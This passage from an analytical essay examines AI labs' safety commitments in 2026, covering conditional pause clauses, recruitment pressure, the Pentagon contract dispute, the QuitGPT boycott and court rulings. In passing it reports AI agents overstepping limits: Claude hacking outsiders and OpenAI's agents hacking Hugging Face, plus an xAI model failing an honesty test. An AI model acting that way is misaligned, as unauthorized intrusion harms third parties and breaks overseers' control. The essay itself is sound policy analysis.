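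| **If nobody knows what rivals are doing** | OpenAI stays strict | Anthropic keeps to its own plans |

OpenAI's clause lets it loosen its safeguards only if it first confirms that the risks have changed, publicly announces the adjustment and judges that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's.

A footnote in the October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic therefore overstates slightly when it now describes its earlier policy as applying "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". OpenAI added a similar clause six months later, so it may have copied Anthropic's exception as well as its commitment.

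A conditional promise can reassure a careful rival. Making a promise is less risky for a developer if it can drop its own restraint once a competitor breaks its word. Competitors also learn that cutting corners will not give them a lasting advantage, because others will stop holding back.

The same condition can also weaken safeguards. Suppose three developers each have safeguards worth 10 points, and each reserves the right to drop to one point above its weakest competitor. A fourth developer, which has promised nothing, releases a dangerous system with safeguards worth 4. The other three can now drop to 5 without breaking a promise. If the fourth then falls to 3, they can fall to 4. Anthropic's reason for not pausing alone is that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", but conditional clauses can have the same result.

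They are also fragile, because a single careless company can trigger them. If each of five rivals independently has a 90% chance of keeping adequate safeguards, the chance that all five will is only 59%. With ten rivals, it is 35%. A clause that required several defections before anyone loosened their safeguards would not be triggered by one reckless competitor, but would leave the careful companies at a disadvantage for longer.

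OpenAI's clause refers to a rival's release, so Anthropic's rewriting of its policy would not trigger it by itself. xAI's release of a model that appeared to fail xAI's own honesty test might, if OpenAI considered that model high-risk. OpenAI makes that judgement itself, just as Anthropic decides when it is confident enough in its rivals to accept stricter rules. Outside evaluators who could confirm each company's safeguards would make it harder for OpenAI to loosen its own on a pretext, or for Anthropic to say that it still could not be sure of its rivals' safeguards.

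### Asking recruits to name their reasons

The other half of Amodei's strategy works through hiring. He says many of Anthropic's hires join because it is known for some responsible practice. When they accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was their reason. "Almost without fail", he writes, other companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have said this. He says a similar effect sometimes occurs among customers and in the media.

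Anthropic's CEO has described this practice for at least two years. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026) quotes him at a 2024 conference as saying that after five such messages "the other company gets really sick of it" and soon has a team doing the same thing.

Hiring pressure works only if a rival thinks refusing a practice costs more than copying it. Suppose the practice would cost a rival $10 million a year, and each good recruit it loses costs it $3 million. If five candidates a year turn it down over the practice, it loses $15 million and should adopt it. If only two of the five turned it down for that reason, it loses $6 million and should not. At that rate, a rival would have to lose more than 330 recruits to justify a model delay that costs $1 billion. Hiring pressure is therefore much better suited to getting rivals to start a research team or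 publish a report than to making them slow down.

The rival also has to believe what candidates tell it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic hires partly for cultural fit, so applicants have a reason to mention a safety practice even if they don't care about it. Other companies could then get a false impression of how much the practice affects recruitment. Mowshowitz calls the dynamic "cool" and thinks its effects are usually good, but he is uneasy about it.

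Amodei makes his request only after a candidate has accepted, which removes some but not all of the incentive to pretend. The recruit may already have given safety as a reason in the interview, and is unlikely to then tell the chief executive that the real reason was different. A rival that copied X because of such messages might also drop it if its recruitment didn't improve.

### Evidence that safety attracts staff

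Amodei's account is hard to check because he does not identify the practice or the companies that copied it, and a rival has little reason to admit that it changed its policies because recruits preferred Anthropic.

Anthropic seems to keep the people it hires. Zarkesh (2026), a former employee, writes in the open letter *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* that few of them leave. That fits Amodei's account, but the letter gives no figures, and people may stay for reasons unrelated to safety.

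Money is an obvious alternative explanation for why people joined Anthropic. When the company listed its shares in November 2026, the average stake among its 5,300 employees was worth more than $40 million at the initial price, Fore reports. An estimated 598 non-founder employees held more than $100 million each. The average is a poor guide to what a typical new recruit held, since people who joined early own far more, but it still shows how well joining had paid.

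It is hard to tell whether people join Anthropic and stay because of pay or principle, since either motive could lead them to do so. When they joined is some evidence, because recruits in 2021 or 2022 could not have known what their shares would be worth, whereas a recruit in the autumn of 2026 had a good idea. The reasons people give are weaker evidence, because it is easier to tell a disappointed employer that you liked Anthropic's safety policy than that you expected to become rich. Pay also matters only to the extent that Anthropic offers more than the rival does, and the other leading developers pay very well too.

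Better evidence would come from candidates who joined Anthropic despite a larger offer elsewhere. Also, if the promise to pause was attracting recruits, the share of candidates who accepted Anthropic's offers should have fallen after the company withdrew the promise in February 2026, especially among safety researchers. Anthropic has those figures and could publish them.

### Calvin's list and Amodei's reply

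A draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices leaked in October 2026. The bill would have overridden significant parts of state law, and Anthropic's defence of it satisfied few critics. On 19 October Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, wrote that the company was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue (Constantin 2026, *I take responsibility*). Calvin listed nine reasons he doubted what Anthropic stood for. Amodei replied publicly two days later. The table is based on the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

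| Calvin's criticisms | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| Designing its own chips, signing $500 billion of computing deals, letting Claude lead 26% of AI development tasks, and spending heavily on computing to speed up AI research | Ordinary business that began before he called for a slower pace |
| Dropping the promise to slow or stop alone, and writing a separate, weaker framework for legal compliance | Necessary for flexibility |
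| Telling Congress that a misconfiguration best explained Claude's hacking of outsiders, remarking that "you can't do safety from second place", and circulating the draft bill | Anthropic could have handled these better, and he takes responsibility |

Shortly before California's law on frontier AI took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework to satisfy it instead of submitting its existing policy. Gallagher calls the new document significantly thinner, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic's detailed promises therefore remained voluntary, and California could enforce only the vague ones. Anthropic wanted to raise standards for everyone, but it declined this opportunity to accept legal liability for its own.

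Amodei answered with a list of nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer. The list included support for California's law when regulation was unpopular, strict filters on biology, and a refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control. Anthropic had its Mythos models in February 2026 but did not release models of that class generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Amodei thinks the delay "likely sacrificed a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. Mowshowitz agrees that the decisions were costly, though he suspects that other considerations forced the company to make several of them.

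The two lists are better evidence of Anthropic's character than of whether its strategy works. A costly decision shows that the company will sometimes put safety before revenue, but it contributes to a race to the top only if rivals then make the same decision. Amodei's own example of the biology filters suggests that they may not. He says that rivals sometimes use the strictness of those filters as a selling point against Anthropic. Those rivals are gaining customers from Anthropic's restraint, like the abstainers in the example of ten firms, whose extra sales made joining a commitment unprofitable. Some developers have still copied the filters, so Anthropic's restraint seems both to encourage imitation and to give rivals a selling point, and nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

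### Whether staying ahead defeats the purpose

Amodei acknowledges a central tension in his strategy. A leading company can do more to raise its rivals' standards, but by leading it also speeds up the whole field. He believes Anthropic's record justifies the risk, and says in a footnote that a trailing company can still drive the race to the top, though less powerfully.

Zarkesh argues that this tension has distorted the company's judgement. He joined Anthropic in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team and resigned around August 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. He thinks the trouble begins with its leaders' sincerity, because people who believe their company is the most likely to do good have a strong moral reason to keep it ahead, and so each compromise that preserves the lead looks justified to them.

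He finds this pattern in the company's history. Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. He counts Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause as one of its concessions to competition.

Zarkesh argues that Anthropic's staff have an incentive to think badly of rivals, because the company justifies its speed partly by saying that others would lead less responsibly. The better it thinks of its rivals, the weaker that justification becomes. The incentive would particularly damage conditional commitments, since Anthropic has promised stricter safeguards only when it is confident that its competitors have them too.

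His letter is one person's account, and much of it concerns motives that outsiders cannot observe. He credits Anthropic with real sacrifices, including its decision to delay training its next model. Amodei could also reply that a company far behind the frontier attracts fewer recruits and less attention, and so would have less to withhold from its rivals. The disagreement depends on how much Anthropic has improved other companies' safety and how much faster they have moved because of it, and nobody has estimated either well. Mowshowitz thinks the tradeoff is a bad one because he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. Someone who thinks those standards are nearly sufficient could accept the same facts and approve of the strategy.

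### The dismissal of three safety researchers at OpenAI

Recruits have the most leverage before they accept an offer. Once inside, they depend on their employer for access to information and permission to share it. The employer can also dismiss them, as OpenAI did with three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in the autumn of 2026.

By 1 October OpenAI had confirmed that the three researchers no longer worked there. A spokesperson said in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* that the company's investigation had found they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October, after the three had published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the company said, without giving details, that the dismissals were a response to a "breach of trust" and "were not about safety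 concerns or speaking out".

*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face hack. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep advanced AI possible to monitor, and the letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

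Both accounts could be partly true. Someone can share information for the sake of safety and still break a reasonable rule, and a company can enforce that rule more strictly against people who have become inconvenient. Outsiders cannot tell how far either account is true without seeing what the researchers shared and how OpenAI has treated similar breaches by other staff.

The case matters for voluntary commitments whichever account is right, because evaluators like METR rely on employees who will talk to them frankly. The researchers wrote that the way OpenAI communicated the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Employees who are unsure what they may say will tend to say less than they are allowed to. Scarce skills did not protect these three as they had protected the thousands who petitioned Google over military work in 2018. A company can replace three specialists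 much more easily than a large part of its staff.

Rivals could use the episode to apply the kind of pressure Amodei describes. Anthropic (2026) publishes, alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, a policy against retaliating against staff who report noncompliance by the company. If safety researchers began turning down jobs at OpenAI and citing such protection as the reason, OpenAI would have to weigh the loss of recruits against its desire to control what staff tell outsiders.

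## The Pentagon dispute and the ChatGPT boycott of 2026

Anthropic's strategy depends on customers rewarding a company for its restraint. In February 2026 one of its most powerful customers, the US Department of Defense, punished it for restraint. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, so the Pentagon dropped it and declared it a risk to national security. OpenAI agreed to take Anthropic's place, and some ChatGPT users quit in protest.

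### Two limits and a deadline

The Pentagon was already using Claude extensively on classified networks for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, according to Amodei's *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to a later court opinion described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

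In January Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 27 February to accept the language. Amodei refused on 26 February.

He opposed mass domestic surveillance on principle, even where it was legal. The US government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved, mainly because he thought current AI was too unreliable. He thought such weapons might eventually prove critical to national defence, and he had offered to help the Pentagon make the technology more reliable.

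The department had threatened to remove Claude from its systems, to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to drop the limits. Amodei called the last two threats contradictory, because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. He said the government had never before applied the label to an American company.

On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. Hegseth formally made the designation on 3 March, and on 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by early September. Amodei (2026) said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, and that Anthropic would challenge it in court.

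### OpenAI's agreement and its rewording

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day the deadline expired. They had begun work on an alternative as the talks with Anthropic deteriorated, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's two limits and added a third, on high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. But the contract allowed "all lawful purposes", the principle Anthropic had rejected.

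| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's first wording | OpenAI's wording after 2 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Surveillance of Americans** | No mass domestic surveillance, even if legal | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, consistent with existing law | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with data bought from brokers |
| **Autonomous weapons** | No fully autonomous weapons with today's AI | No independent control of weapons where law or department policy requires a human | No change announced |
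| **Military intelligence agencies such as the NSA** | Supports lawful foreign intelligence work | No exclusion in the published passages | Excluded without a new agreement |

OpenAI argued that its agreement had more safeguards than Anthropic's earlier contract. The company said it would provide its models only through the cloud, run its own safety software and have security-cleared staff involved. These controls could matter more than the contract's wording, since a company that runs the system can see some misuse and block it. Outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's account of how well the controls work on classified projects.

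Critics found a gap in the first version. It protected "private information", which arguably did not include location or browsing data that the government had bought. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the defence official Emil Michael to rework the contract. On 2 March the company announced new language that explicitly covered commercially acquired data. Altman told his staff that OpenAI should not have rushed out the deal and that it had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Axios reported at the time that the two sides had agreed on the new language but had not signed it.

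The new wording was an improvement, but it bars only "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking. The Pentagon could argue that an analysis aimed at foreigners was neither, even if it also swept in many Americans. The Intercept (2026) wrote that OpenAI's muddled messaging that week raised further questions about its willingness to do the government's bidding. According to TechRadar, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that the first version had left "legitimate questions unanswered" and that the update addressed them. But he added that the world should not have to rely on trust in AI companies or intelligence agencies.

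The announced changes did not alter the weapons clause, which prohibits OpenAI's models from directing a particular weapon only if department policy requires human control of it. OpenAI replies that its contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so a later change would not loosen the limits. It also says that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, which the contract does not allow.

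### Rival companies and their staff

Although OpenAI undercut Anthropic commercially, it publicly defended the company, telling the government that Anthropic should not receive the supply-chain label and asking the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms. Altman was still pressing for this on 2 March. A Pentagon official told Axios that Anthropic had not wanted a reasonable discussion because its leaders had "personal vendettas".

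The Pentagon had other options too. According to press reports, xAI had agreed days before the deadline to let the military use its Grok model on classified systems. Google accepted "any lawful purpose" for its Gemini models in April, over its employees' objections.

Townhall reported that almost 500 OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter during the dispute, urging their companies to hold to the same limits as Anthropic. This made strategic sense because the Pentagon would have struggled to replace all the leading suppliers at once. But each company had reason to fear being the last to hold out, since it would lose the work and perhaps be punished. The employees could not assure either company that the other would refuse. OpenAI signed with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline, so the companies never refused jointly.

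### Who counts as a boycotter

QuitGPT, the campaign behind the boycott, began before the Pentagon dispute. Activists started it after public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports Trump, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. In early February, QuitGPT promised on its website to end the boycott once OpenAI's executives stopped donating to Trump, Republicans and an industry-backed political fund. This condition did not mention military contracts.

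The dispute gave the campaign a much larger audience. Farrant (2026) reported in *'Cancel ChatGPT'* that by 2 March the campaign claimed more than 1.5 million people had taken action. The claimed total soon rose to 2.5 million and reached four million by June.

These figures include people who supported the boycott without necessarily leaving ChatGPT. The 2.5 million included people who had cancelled a subscription, pledged to stop using the app or shared news of the boycott on social media, according to FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*. QuitGPT later said it had based the four million on website signatures, social media share counts and "credible app usage data", as quoted in Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*. Someone who signed on the website and shared a post might be counted twice, and someone who shared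 a post might never have used ChatGPT.

Even if the 2.5 million figure is accurate, it was only about 0.3% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. But that percentage understates the possible damage, because most people use ChatGPT free and paying customers contribute far more to OpenAI's revenue. If all 2.5 million had cancelled a $20 monthly subscription, OpenAI would have lost $600 million a year. If one in ten had done so, it would have lost $60 million. Fortune (2026) put the value of the Pentagon deal at up to $200 million, which is what about 833,000 such subscribers pay in a year. The campaign could therefore have cost OpenAI more than the contract was worth, or much less, depending on how many paying subscribers cancelled, and neither side has published that number.

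### The first week in the app stores

Better evidence comes from Sensor Tower, a company that estimates how people use apps. US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295% from Friday to Saturday 28 February, according to *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). Over the four days to 3 March, they averaged three times the previous month's level. One-star reviews rose by 775% on the Saturday.

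Claude's US downloads roughly doubled in two days, growing by 37% on Friday and another 51% on Saturday. Most of Friday's increase came before news of OpenAI's deal had spread, which suggests that some people were rewarding Anthropic before they had a reason to punish OpenAI. By Saturday Claude was the most downloaded free iPhone app in the US.

Percentages like these can make a small loss of users look large. Uninstalls can quadruple in a day and still involve only a small share of an app's users, and Sensor Tower's public figures do not include the number of uninstalls. People who delete the app can also keep their accounts and use ChatGPT in a browser. ChatGPT's US downloads rose by 14% on Friday, then fell by 13% on Saturday and 5% on Sunday, which left them only about 6% below Thursday's level.

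The figures on use are mixed. Daily US users of the ChatGPT app fell by 13% on Saturday and 5% on Sunday, but were only 2% lower than a week earlier, so much of the drop was probably the usual weekend dip. US visits to ChatGPT's website on Sunday were 17% lower than a week earlier. Worldwide, daily app users rose by 3% on Monday.

Claude was also becoming more popular before the dispute peaked. It ranked 124th in Apple's US store on 28 January and had climbed about 100 places by 22 February. In that period Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements mocking OpenAI's decision to put ads in ChatGPT. It had also recently released a feature that let people import their saved information from another chatbot. The refusal probably took Claude from a high rank to first place, but it does not explain the whole climb.

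### Whether users stayed away

The protest lasted longer than a weekend. *State of AI 2026*, another Sensor Tower analysis (Huang, 2026), reports that US uninstalls of ChatGPT peaked in the week of 9–15 March at about three times their usual level. In the period it covers, Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT only from 1 to 5 March, but ChatGPT's lead in June was still much narrower than before March.

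TechRadar's *The end of the AI honeymoon?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT uninstalls had fallen back towards the average by June. This shows that fewer people were leaving, but not whether those who had left came back. Researchers would have to follow the same people from March through the rest of the year to see whether they reinstalled ChatGPT or renewed their subscriptions. The available market data stop in early summer and describe whole audiences rather than individuals.

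ChatGPT's total audience kept growing. In May it became the fastest app to reach one billion monthly users, according to Sensor Tower (2026). Including its website, ChatGPT had more than 1.1 billion, compared with 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude, as Mehta (2026) reported in *ChatGPT’s market share slips below 50% for first time*.

ChatGPT's rivals were growing faster, and its share of the worldwide market fell below half for the first time in March. It stood at 46.4% at the end of May. In the US, Claude's share rose from 4.4% to nearly 14% in the year to May. Huang thinks many people who deleted ChatGPT in the protest switched to Claude.

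It is unclear how much of this was due to the boycott. *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half* (Pearl, 2026) lists other troubles that OpenAI had that year, including the arrival of advertising in ChatGPT and a sudden change of strategy towards business customers. Anthropic spent nearly thirteen times as much on US advertising in the first quarter as it had a year earlier. Gemini also gained users in several large markets, mainly because Google builds it into Android phones and its other products. Some users may have left ChatGPT for Gemini over the Pentagon deal, but Google had accepted similar terms by the end of April.

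Some of Claude's new users may also have misunderstood what they were rewarding. Pearl says Anthropic became "a sort of folk hero" but thinks the reputation was probably somewhat unearned, since the company had never objected to military use in general. Customers reward the restraint they believe a company has shown, and news coverage of a complicated contract dispute may lead them to overestimate it.

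### Why people join a boycott and which companies give in

*The Boycott Puzzle* (John and Klein, 2003) identifies two reasons why it is puzzling that anyone joins a boycott. One customer is too small to affect a large company, and people can free-ride on a boycott that others keep up. Both apply to the ChatGPT boycott. Cancelling a subscription takes $240 a year from a company that earns billions, and any protection from surveillance that OpenAI added to its contract would also cover Americans who kept their subscriptions.

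People boycott for personal as well as strategic reasons. In *Why we Boycott*, Klein, Smith and John tested their explanation during a real boycott of a multinational company that had closed factories. People who found the closures outrageous were more likely to take part, but only a minority of them did. Participation was predicted by the desire to make a difference, the chance to feel better about oneself, the arguments people saw against boycotting, and the sacrifice of giving up the product.

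By those measures, ChatGPT was an easy target for a boycott. Users could switch in minutes to a free product of similar quality and post a screenshot of their cancelled subscription to show others. But they can return just as quickly when OpenAI releases a better model, which makes the pressure fragile.

Boycotts can succeed without hurting sales. King (2008), in *A political mediation model of corporate response to social movement activism*, studied newspaper reports of US boycotts from 1990 to 2005 and found that companies were more likely to give in when a boycott attracted a lot of media attention, especially if their sales or reputation had already been declining. *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) used boycotts from the same years to separate damage to a company's business from damage to its image through the media. According to a summary by the Kellogg School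 of Management, King suggested that civil rights-era boycotts worked by reducing profits, while more recent ones have their greatest influence through reputation.

King's research draws only on boycotts that newspapers covered. Leaving out unnoticed campaigns probably makes boycotts in general look more effective than they are. This matters less for QuitGPT, which got worldwide coverage.

QuitGPT's organisers had a similar theory. In mid-February their website argued that ChatGPT's lead was "fragile" because it was losing market share and OpenAI was spending far more than it earned. They hoped to make an example of the company so that other chief executives would "think twice" about supporting Trump. OpenAI did have the weaknesses that King associates with concessions. King has also found that boycotts that make headlines cause larger falls in share prices and are more likely to change a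 company's behaviour, according to the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research. But OpenAI had no publicly traded shares in March 2026, so the boycott could not alarm its managers through a daily fall in the share price, which is one of the usual ways boycotts do so.

King also suspects boycotts are losing force as they become more common. He said companies might do better to "wait it out", because the public cannot pay attention to any one controversy for long.

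### What happened at Goya and at a Korean dairy

The best-known study of how boycotts affect sales, *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu, 2022), supports his advice. In July 2020 the chief executive of Goya, a US company that sells Latin American food, praised Trump at the White House. Latino leaders called for a boycott, and Trump's supporters organised a buycott. The study measured the combined effect using individual households' purchase records.

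Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line?* (2023) describes a study of 33,486 households that had bought a Goya product at least once in 2019 or 2020. The researchers matched the households to county election results and adjusted for seasons, prices, holidays and the pandemic. Goya's sales rose by 22% in the two weeks after the remarks, and by 56.4% in heavily Republican counties. The increase disappeared within three weeks. An extra 22% for two weeks is less than 1% of a year's sales.

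News coverage had suggested the opposite. More than 1,500 headlines mentioned Goya, but only 18 of the stories mentioned the buycott. Latino customers, Goya's core market, did not cut their purchases. According to SciTechDaily, the researchers found a modest boycott effect in heavily Democratic counties that lasted up to eight weeks. Some of the new buyers may have been responding to the publicity rather than supporting Trump.

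Goya was harder to boycott than ChatGPT. Only about 7% of US households bought its products regularly, so few people could boycott it, while anyone could join the buycott. Some of its products, such as its Adobo seasoning, had no close substitute. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users who could leave, and it had several good rivals. The protesters' buycott also sent money to Anthropic, so it didn't offset the boycott of OpenAI.

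A boycott in South Korea lasted much longer. *Corporate Social Responsibility and Consumer Choice* estimates that after revelations of unethical management at one of the country's largest dairy companies, the company's sales over 12 months were almost 8% lower than they would otherwise have been, a loss of 8.1 million litres. The estimate depends on how well a model of brand choice predicts what shoppers would have bought without the boycott. The boycott may have lasted because shoppers could easily switch to another brand of milk. If so, ChatGPT was more exposed to a long boycott than Goya. But a new AI model can give users a reason to switch back, whereas milk changes little from month to month.

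### What the boycott changed

OpenAI changed its contract just three days after signing it, and the boycott plausibly added urgency. On the day Altman announced the new wording, ChatGPT received more than 5,000 one-star reviews and Claude overtook it in US downloads. But OpenAI was also under other pressure. Its own researchers were raising doubts about the text, and Altman had tried to answer thousands of questions about it in public. The amendment fixed a legal gap concerning purchased data, which was unrelated to QuitGPT's original demands, so experts and staff probably determined what OpenAI changed.

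An internal OpenAI timeline would help separate these influences. If Altman contacted Michael before the uninstall figures came in, the boycott deserves less credit. Drafts of the amendment might also show who proposed the sentence about commercial data.

The boycott achieved much less beyond that. OpenAI kept the contract and its "all lawful purposes" language. In June, QuitGPT was still asking people to leave, so OpenAI's executives had presumably not met its original condition on political donations. The campaign also wanted to deter other companies, but it seems to have failed to deter them from military work. Google had seen what happened to OpenAI and signed its own agreement about two months later.

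The clearest change was in Anthropic's sales. Its US revenue from subscriptions bought in the Claude app rose 28% on 27 February and another 25% the next day, about 60% in total. At the same assumed price of $20 a month, Anthropic would need about 833,000 extra subscribers for a year to replace $200 million. That is about 0.3% of the 245 million people who used Claude each month by May. Subscriptions from supporters may well have made up for the lost contract, though Anthropic has not said how many subscribers it gained because of the dispute.

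Anthropic attracted customers because it was the only company that had visibly refused. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had also refused, users would have had no reason to switch to Claude over the issue, and each company would have lost military revenue without gaining customers. A buycott therefore gives one company a reason to stand out but does little to hold a whole industry to the same limit. To hold the industry to it, customers would have to punish every company that gave way, and there is little sign that they punished Google.

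### A penalty for keeping a limit

In the Pentagon dispute, the government penalised Anthropic for keeping a limit and gave the work to a competitor that accepted broader terms. This was the opposite of regulatory favour, where a government rewards companies for keeping their commitments.

The Pentagon first declined to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms. Amodei accepted its right to do this and offered to help it move to another supplier. The Pentagon then put the supply-chain label on Anthropic, which also affects what other companies can buy. Amodei said the label applied only to work done directly for the Pentagon, but a cautious contractor may not want to use Claude on some projects while keeping it out of others. After the appeals court upheld the decision, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What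 Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

A simple example shows why the second step matters for other companies. Suppose keeping a limit costs a company a contract worth 2 units but attracts customers worth 4. The company gains 2 by keeping its word. If the government adds a penalty of 3, the company loses 1 instead, even though its customers are as loyal as before. A rival considering the same limit must also consider that customers may be less attentive the second time. If the limit attracts customers worth only 1 to the rival, it loses 1 without the penalty and 4 with it.

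Governments usually add to the pressure of a boycott. McDonnell and colleagues found that boycotted companies received fewer government contracts and fewer invitations to appear before Congress, and that politicians returned more of these companies' donations. Politicians apparently did not want to be seen with an unpopular company. But in 2026 the government gave OpenAI a contract just before the boycott surged, and kept it in place afterwards. The boycotters were partly protesting against the government, so officials had little reason to distance themselves from OpenAI.

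The Pentagon had a serious argument. Elected governments and the officials they appoint are responsible for military decisions, and a supplier that can restrict how the armed forces use its product has some power over those decisions. The department said it had no intention of spying on Americans and that the law, not a private company, should set the limits. Software suppliers also keep more control than most arms manufacturers, because they can update or withdraw a model after selling access to it.

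The agreement with OpenAI weakens the claim that Anthropic's terms were intolerable. Within days the Pentagon accepted a written limit on domestic surveillance, and OpenAI kept control of its safety software. A Pentagon official told Axios that the new language showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". If so, the remaining disagreement was over autonomous weapons, over whether a supplier may set limits stricter than the law, or over Anthropic itself. Only the first two are good reasons to treat a company's product as a security risk.

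### Conflicting decisions in two courts

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. A federal court in California ruled in Anthropic's favour on one of the designations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, reached the opposite result on the other designation, voting two to one to uphold the Pentagon's decision under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for its conclusion that continuing to build Claude into its systems posed a security risk that the law covers. Judge Neomi Rao agreed, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

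The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence how its models behave was itself a risk. In *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, an approving account on a conservative blog, Eastman (2026) summarises the central point as the Pentagon's freedom not to depend on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. On this view, Anthropic could be dangerous without being hostile or dishonest if one of its openly stated limits might stop the software from working when the military needed it.

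That reasoning could apply to any AI company that promises to refuse certain uses and has the technical means to keep its promise, because it can interfere with a customer in the same way Anthropic can. OpenAI, for example, runs its own safety software and says it can terminate its contract if the government breaks the terms. A company that wanted to avoid the label would have reason to make its promises vague or give up the ability to enforce them.

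On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the decision. In its petition, the company argues that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny. It also argues that Hegseth did not give Anthropic the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with the California ruling. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company warned that US businesses now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The Pentagon declined to comment.

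The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the government in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and Anthropic could still lose if the full court reheard the case.

A victory would remove the label and make it riskier for officials to punish the next company that refuses. But the Pentagon would not have to buy Claude. It could still require "any lawful use" in its contracts and buy from the several rivals that have accepted that term.

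## Rival laboratories try to slow down together in 2026

On the day Anthropic's deadline expired in February 2026, OpenAI agreed to take over Anthropic's work for the Pentagon. By the autumn, leaders of both companies were calling for the whole industry to slow down. By early December each company had given something up in support of that call, but they had not agreed on a limit. Amodei said he wanted one because AI had been greatly speeding up its own development since about the summer and because OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face.

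### Words, costly acts and answers to rivals

| Date in 2026 | Move | Type |
|---|---|---|
| July | 1,171 employees of frontier developers ask the US government to help create ways to slow AI progress | Words |
| By mid-September | OpenAI pauses some of its training and testing | Costly act, after its own failure |
| Mid-September | Amodei proposes three steps and promises outside evaluators access to Anthropic | Words, with one commitment |
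| 22 November | OpenAI publishes its pretraining loss and proposes common limits | Costly act, partly an answer to Amodei |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a training delay of at least six weeks and a 14-day waiting period | Costly act |
| 30 November | Altman and Brockman call for limits on superintelligence | Words |
| 4 December | Anthropic publishes its own pretraining loss | Costly act and an answer to OpenAI |

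The July statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. Amodei, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, all signed it, as did senior researchers at Google and Meta. It placed no obligations on their employers, so no company could later break it. Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

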